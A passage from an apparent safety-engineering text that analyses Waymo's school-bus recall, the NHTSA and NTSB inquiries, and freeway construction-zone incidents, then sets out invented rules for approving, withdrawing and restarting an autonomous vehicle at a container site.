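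Waymo explained one cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. According to Waymo, this feature caused the problem only after a software release on 20 August changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. A car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing.

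The feature became dangerous without being changed. The fault appeared when the feature used the new predictions beside a stopped school bus. Tests of the new predictions alone and tests of the feature with the old predictions could both have gone well.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on too early; Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
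| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to install a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas |
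| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

Waymo's own monitoring detected the September case, which had not led to a citation. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. Even so, eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time.

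The Austin school district asked for a quicker measure in a letter listing 19 incidents: that Waymo stop driving at the times when children travel to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request and considered its recent software fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

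The fix made the car prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way. But CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reports that by late January 2026, Austin had recorded at least four more violations since the update.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later cases, which happened on the clear, dry morning of 12 January. The car correctly stopped for the bus and was the first vehicle to do so. It then asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

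Correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented this, because the car relied on a human assistant's wrong answer. An analyst who began with the unsafe action, "drives past a school bus that is still loading", would have had reason to examine that answer as well as the software. Engineers who began with the faulty release had less reason to examine the answer.

There may have been other causes. In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, fewer than the number of incidents Austin alone had listed, although not every incident leads to a citation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations between May 2025 and January 2026. If any of them came before the August release, the new predictions can't have caused them. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung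 and Carlson, 2026) mentions a December meeting at which Waymo and the Austin district discussed collecting data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests the company was also looking at how well its cars recognise the signals.

Waymo's chief safety officer replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. He cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. But human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison would use violations per encounter, and even a favourable rate would not show that the repair had worked.

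NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says most of the violations came after Waymo had finished installing the fix (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording and reporting the violation. Knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars met in those months would make the claim much easier to judge.

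### Who may change, stop and restart the vehicle

Given these cases, an owner will want to decide in advance who does what when something changes. The next table gives invented rules of this kind for the container site.

| Question | Rule on the site |
|---|---|
| Who accepts the system? | The safety manager approves each version in writing, for stated routes, hours and speeds |
| Who owns the data? | A named data manager keeps the stored images and a test set that the supplier never sees |
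| What must the supplier disclose? | Any change to the model, training images, labelling rules or camera, a month ahead, with separate results for day and dusk |
| Which indicators does the site track? | Dusk encounters each week, detector misses that the scanner caught, false alarms, wrong releases and near misses |
| What triggers a new hazard analysis? | A new version, a dusk share above 10 per cent, five caught misses in a month, new clothing or equipment, or any injury |
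| Who can withdraw the vehicle? | Any operator or shift supervisor can park it at once; only the safety manager can return it to service |

The limit of 10 per cent comes from the drift calculation. At that share the detector misses about 29 people a year, 50 per cent more than when the owner accepted it. Setting the limit there allows the analysis to begin well before the figure reaches 67. The person who schedules the collections also needs to know the limit, because that person can exceed it without going near the vehicle.

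A new hazard analysis can reuse parts of the old one. After the collections move, the team can keep the braking calculations and the list of unsafe commands, and review the entries that mention light, the camera or the number of people on foot. A new detector version requires more work, because the team can't tell from the supplier's description which of the old causes still apply.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish recovery after a safe failure from recovery after an unsafe one. If a failed train has come to a halt, the railway takes it out of service, but after a crash the railway may have to revise the signalling. They consider learning from failures suitable where some failures are acceptable. For systems that are too important to fail, they suggest using the same techniques to detect near misses early. Passing a bus without a collision is one such near miss, and so is a case where only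 the scanner detects a worker.

The power to withdraw a system helps only if someone uses it in time. Waymo did so for another hazard, according to its filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving until engineers had found and addressed the causes. One cause resembled the school-bus fault, because the software had prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the construction zone. Waymo began installing an update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

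In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. The ban lasts until the company shows that its corrections work. Waymo had stopped quickly in May, but the new incursions suggest that it resumed on evidence that was too weak.

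The container site's owner can reduce this risk by setting the conditions for a restart before there is pressure to resume. If the vehicle has stopped running at dusk because the detector misses 1 per cent of people then, the owner might require 300 staged crossings with dummies in varied clothing and postures. With no misses, that would give 95 per cent confidence that the new miss rate is below 1 per cent under the staged conditions. At 20 crossings an evening, the test takes 15 evenings. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.3 per cent would still fail about six times in ten, so the owner may prefer a longer test that allows a few misses. The owner has to set this number in the plan before testing starts.
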